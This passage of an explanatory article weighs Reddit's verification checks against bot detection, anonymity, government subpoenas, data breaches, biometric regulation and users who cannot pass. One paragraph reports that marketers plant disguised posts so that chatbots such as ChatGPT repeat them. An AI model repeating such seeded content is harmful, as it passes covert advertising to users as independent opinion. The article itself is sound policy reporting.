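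Reddit also reported that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%, but press accounts give different baselines. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) compared the first quarter with the previous three months, while The Star compared it with the same quarter a year earlier. A 20% fall would be much more impressive over three months than over a year.

None of these figures shows how many bots remain. Removals can rise because the filters have improved or because more bots have arrived. A fall in exposure to spam is better evidence, but Reddit can presumably count only the spam it eventually recognised, so the total would not include an account as convincing as the 13 in the Zurich experiment.

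Estimating what the filters miss requires knowing how many fake accounts there were. The Zurich case allows this because the researchers came forward. An older case allows a rougher estimate. In 2018 Reddit banned 944 accounts tied to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation. According to Novaknown, 282 of them had earned some karma, and Reddit's routine moderation had removed 145 of those, or 51%, before the investigation began. The true share may be lower, since the total includes only the accounts Reddit eventually found.

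In both cases the filters caught somewhat more than half of the accounts. Two cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and both predate the systems Reddit described in July 2026, which may catch more.

Reddit's detection systems already face covert marketing, which resembles the Zurich experiment. Companies plant posts that look like ordinary opinions, hoping chatbots such as ChatGPT will repeat them. Because people run these campaigns, checking that a person is present would do little to stop them, so Reddit has to rely on detection. The head of one marketing agency told Bloomberg, in the report that The Star carried, that ChatGPT had cited some of the agency's posts within a day of their creation. Reddit has since removed some of them.

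## What the checks mean for anonymity

When Huffman promised that Reddit would never want to know users' names, he was describing only one kind of anonymity. Reddit users may want to stay unknown to any of four parties:

- Other users can see a username and usually the account's past posts.
- Reddit can also see technical records, such as the internet (IP) address a person connects from.
- A verifying service such as Persona sees whatever the user submits to it.
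- A court or government can demand records from any of these companies and compare them.

| Check | Other users | Reddit | Verifying service | Court or government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Learn nothing | Learns that somebody approved a request | No such service | Gains almost nothing beyond Reddit's existing records |
| World ID | Learn nothing | Could learn which accounts share an owner | May scan the eyes but needs no name | Could demand the list of linked accounts |
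| Persona, selfie | Learn nothing | Learns an estimated age | Sees a face | Could demand the image before Persona deletes it |
| Persona, government ID | Learn nothing | Learns a date of birth | Sees a name and a face | Could demand the name before Persona deletes it |
| Apple or Google account | Learn nothing | Learns an age range | Already knows the account holder | Could ask Apple or Google, as it can now |
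| Age prediction | Learn nothing | Forms a guess about age | May see an email address | Could demand the guess |

The first column assumes that Reddit doesn't display the results. Even then, the checks don't protect users' anonymity from other users. The Zurich researchers' software profiled people from their posting histories, and anyone else can try to do the same.

Users were never fully anonymous to Reddit. Reddit's *Privacy Policy* (2026) does not require a real name, but lists device identifiers, search terms and pages visited among the data the company collects. Reddit also infers attributes such as age range and gender. It deletes IP addresses after 100 days, except for the one used to create the account.

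World ID could reduce this kind of anonymity without revealing a name. It can supply a code that shows when the same person verifies twice. If Reddit stored that code, it would know that someone's gardening account and their account about an abusive marriage had the same owner. The code could have linked the Zurich team's 13 accounts, but it would also link other users' accounts. Using a different code for each subreddit would largely avoid this, and would still let Reddit limit each person to one account per subreddit.

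### Joining two companies' records

In March 2026 Huffman promised that no system would expose a user's identity to Reddit or their Reddit activity to an outside firm. He went further on government ID, writing that Reddit never sees the document, "so your Reddit data cannot be tied to you". That doesn't follow, because even if each company holds only half of the information, a court can order both to hand over what they have.

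TechCrunch illustrated the danger in May 2025 with the example of a teenager asking about abortion. Suppose she lives in an American state that bans it, and the police want to know who wrote the post. To find out from a verification check, they would need three things:

1. Reddit's record of the post and account, with a reference number or time that identifies the account's check.
2. The verifier's record of the same check, with a name, document or photograph attached.
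3. Legal orders that reach both companies before either deletes its part.

A passkey involves no verifier, so the police could not get the second item. World ID would make it hard to get, because the service needs no name and the signed copy of the Orb's image stays on the user's phone. A Persona selfie provides a face, which the police might be able to identify, and a passport provides a name.

Persona's deletion policy is the main protection in those last two cases. The longest retention period either company has given is seven days, so police investigating a month-old post would ordinarily find nothing. They might do better with an order to preserve records of future checks. A teenager is also unlikely to face a document check, because that check is meant to let adults prove their age.

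The police have an easier way to identify a user that doesn't rely on the checks. They could get the sign-up IP address from Reddit and ask the internet provider which customer was using it. An email address or phone number on the account might also lead to a name. Document checks therefore add the most risk for users who signed up with a throwaway email address and hid their IP address, because a passport might be the only record connecting their name to the account.

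US authorities have tried to unmask a Reddit user in the Pacific Northwest who had criticised Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The Intercept's *A Redditor Criticized ICE. Trump Is Trying to Unmask Them* (2026) reported that on 4 March 2026 an ICE agent demanded the user's name, address and phone number under a 1930 tariff law, and asked Reddit to keep the demand secret. Reddit told the user two days later. The user's lawyers went to court, and the government withdrew the demand.

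Four days later, federal prosecutors ordered Reddit to appear in Washington before a grand jury, a panel that meets in secret to decide whether to bring charges. They wanted records for a period about three times as long. David Greene, senior counsel at the digital-rights group EFF, told The Intercept that free-speech protections are at their weakest before a grand jury. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE's Tactics*, the Justice Department moved to grand jury subpoenas in at least two cases after users challenged its earlier demands.

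Reddit responds that it does not volunteer information to governments, objects to overbroad requests and notifies users whenever it can. The notice it gave in the ICE case supports this, since the user could not otherwise have gone to court. Whittaker (2026) reported in *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* that the company also pushed back on four grand jury subpoenas about ICE-related content in the first half of 2026, on the grounds that the users appeared to be exercising their First Amendment rights.

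Still, Reddit usually complies with legal demands. It received 1,179 requests in the first half of 2025, about two-thirds of them from US agencies. According to The Intercept, Reddit disclosed information in 82% of the US cases. Most requests concerned child safety, so that figure does not show how often Reddit gives up users' names over political speech.

The public sees only some of these demands. *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (Trujillo, 2026) warned that EFF's list was probably an undercount, because subpoenas usually become public only when a user challenges one or a company reports it. EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) have since supported a challenge to a grand jury subpoena in a sealed case, according to *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (Trujillo, 2026). In November four users of other platforms filed a class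 action over similar subpoenas to Bluesky, X and Meta, according to *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (ACLU, 2026).

These disputes show that the objection is realistic, although they do not involve verification records. A government could subpoena an outside verifier directly, and Reddit's willingness to fight would then help little unless the verifier was willing to fight too. The surest protection is for neither company to keep anything that could connect the two sets of records.

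### Breaches at outside firms

Criminals may also steal the data. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had compromised a customer-service contractor and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The contractor had the photos because it handled users' appeals against Discord's decisions about their age.

Reddit's arrangement has two safeguards against a similar leak. Reddit does not receive the photographs, so a breach of its systems would not expose them, and Persona deletes them soon after the check. Persona also tells Reddit users that it uses their data only to verify age and prevent fraud, and that it does not sell the data or train AI on it.

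Prompt deletion protects people who verified before the attackers arrived, but it does much less for those who verify while the attackers are inside. An intruder who goes unnoticed for three months could copy each new document before Persona deletes it. Outsiders also have to trust that deletion happens as described, which is hard when the companies' retention periods conflict.

The Discord case also shows that privacy promises need to cover appeals as well as the main check. Reviewers need evidence to decide an appeal, so a company may keep documents from difficult cases even if it deletes the rest. Reddit would need limits on any documents its staff or contractors collected while handling complaints that were as strict as those for the main check.

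A passkey avoids the problem because there is no collection of documents to steal. If attackers copied Reddit's database of public keys, they could not use those keys to approve requests, and the keys would not reveal anyone's face or name.

### Eyes and faces

World ID has drawn the most attention from regulators because it scans irises, which people cannot replace as they would a stolen password. Reddit has not adopted World ID.

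Spain's data-protection regulator temporarily banned the project's scans in March 2024 after complaints, including some about the scanning of minors. In May 2024 Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning there. The commissioner found the collection of face and iris images unnecessary and excessive, and objected to the project keeping images for up to ten years to train its AI. The commissioner argued that the project did not need a picture of someone's face to establish that they were human, since the staff beside the Orb could see that.

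This is a good argument against using an Orb to show presence, but it is less persuasive against using one for proof of personhood. An employee can see that a visitor is human but cannot tell whether the visitor has already enrolled somewhere else.

In December 2024, Bavaria's data-protection authority ordered the project to give users a way to delete their data that complied with European law, and to erase some records it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. But the system can't recognise someone who tries to enrol again unless it keeps something derived from their eye, so a person whose data was completely deleted could get a second ID.

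The project appealed, arguing that it no longer stores complete iris codes, the strings of numbers it computes from an image of the eye. It splits each code into fragments held by separate organisations, which can check for a match without reassembling the code. The project considers the result anonymous, in which case the right to deletion would not apply.

The split makes theft much harder, since an attacker would have to compromise several organisations. It does not fully answer the authority's concern, because the fragments still allow the system to recognise a particular person's eyes, as they are designed to. The courts will have to decide whether European law counts such data as anonymous. If Reddit adopted World ID, the answer would affect its users even though Reddit never received an iris image.

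A Face ID scan never leaves the phone, but a Persona selfie does, so the selfie has more in common with an Orb scan than with Face ID.

Many users may not care about the distinction. Alexis Ohanian, one of Reddit's founders, responded to Huffman's March interview in a post that Engadget included. He agreed that something had to be done about fake content, but added, "I just don't know how to sell face-scanning to redditors". He doubted that users would accept the idea, and a sound technical design doesn't settle that. Reddit could help its case by offering a PIN first and describing the check as unlocking a device, which is more accurate than calling it a face scan.

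### From rare checks to general ones

Huffman has ruled out sitewide human verification, and Biometric Update quoted Reddit's assurance that requests "will be rare". Critics can reply that Reddit could change this policy if its bot problem got worse. Once the system exists, extending it to every new account would be fairly easy.

The spread of Reddit's age checks gives some support to this worry. They began with mature content in Britain, and within 17 months Reddit had announced age prediction for the whole world. Regulators also pushed for age checks. When it fined Reddit, Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO (2026), said that services with a minimum age must enforce it with "robust age assurance methods". No comparable law makes Reddit check that adults are human, so the human checks may not spread in the same way. Reddit also chose to predict ages rather than check everyone's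 documents, which suggests it has some interest in sparing users the trouble.

The plan for a "primarily logged-in experience", which Huffman announced on 29 October 2026, brought the worry closer to ordinary readers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Reddit plans to make logins the norm*, Huffman gave four reasons:

- Reddit could personalise what people see.
- It could sell better-targeted advertising.
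- It could comply more easily with safety regulations.
- It could protect its data, because most unauthorised scraping happens through pages that need no login.

Reddit has a substantial advertising motive. Its chief operating officer, Jen Wong, told Axios that logged-in users are about five times as engaged as logged-out ones (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). The change would affect most visitors, since 59% of the site's daily users in the third quarter, or 76.8 million people, were logged out, as Oberoi (2026) calculated in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*.

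Reddit plans to start with tests outside the US. The homepage will stay open to everyone, and people who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the linked content. Fischer also reported that Reddit says logged-in users will not have to reveal their real names.

Logging in doesn't verify that a user is human, and the plan doesn't require anyone who signs up to complete a passkey check, have their eyes scanned or submit a document.

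It would nevertheless reduce readers' anonymity towards Reddit. Someone who reads a forum about abortion without an account leaves an IP address and perhaps a cookie. If the same person logs in, Reddit can attach the visit to a username, an email address and everything else the account has done. Reddit had already begun requiring a login in July for Old Reddit, the earlier version of its website. Slashdot's *Reddit Will Require You To Log In To Use Old Reddit* covered a discussion in which someone posting as Nestramutat defended the change by pointing out that it attached an account ID to every malicious request, though it also attaches one to every innocent request.

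Reddit is relaunching an incognito mode in its app. People can use it to browse and search without affecting their logged-in accounts, but they cannot comment. The mode should keep sensitive searches from shaping their recommendations, but incognito modes do not normally hide a user's IP address from the website.

The plan also shows how quickly an assurance can become outdated. The Reddit privacy policy that took effect on 1 July 2026 said, "If you want to just browse, you don't need an account." Less than four months later, Huffman announced that this would largely change. He was open about it, and the policy had never promised that the arrangement would be permanent. But users who are told that human checks will remain rare have reason to ask what would make Reddit reconsider.

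Reddit could make a firmer commitment by publishing the number of accounts it challenges each month and announcing any wider use of the checks in advance. Users could then see whether the checks were still "rare".

### People who can't pass

Some genuine users will be unable to complete a check. Passkeys are the least demanding option, since a computer or password manager can store one, so users don't need an iPhone. They can still be awkward for people who rely on a library computer or share a device with a relative. World ID would exclude more people because it accepts only adults, while Reddit allows users from the age of 13. Its eye scan also requires visiting an Orb, though Huffman noted that World ID has other options.

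Persona accepts either a selfie or a document, which helps adults who have no passport or driving licence. But if the software mistakes one of them for a teenager, they have no document to correct the error. They can take another selfie, but it may produce the same wrong estimate.

Reddit may also mistake a person for a bot. Someone who pastes in prepared answers, for example, might post fast enough to look automated. Huffman's main reply is that most users will never receive a verification request. That limits the number of mistakes, but a person could still lose access to a support forum because of one.

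The privacy protections can make mistakes harder to correct. Persona tells users that it cannot override a decision and directs them to the business that requested the check. But Reddit has never seen the selfie, and if Persona has already deleted it, nobody can review it. Keeping the selfie for appeals would solve that problem but create the risk that Discord's users faced.

For human checks, Reddit could avoid most of this by offering people who can't use a passkey a different test, such as a short written exchange with a member of staff. An AI agent might pass it, so it would be weaker evidence that a human is present. Reddit could reasonably accept that evidence for an account with years of ordinary activity, and be stricter with a day-old account that has a hundred posts.
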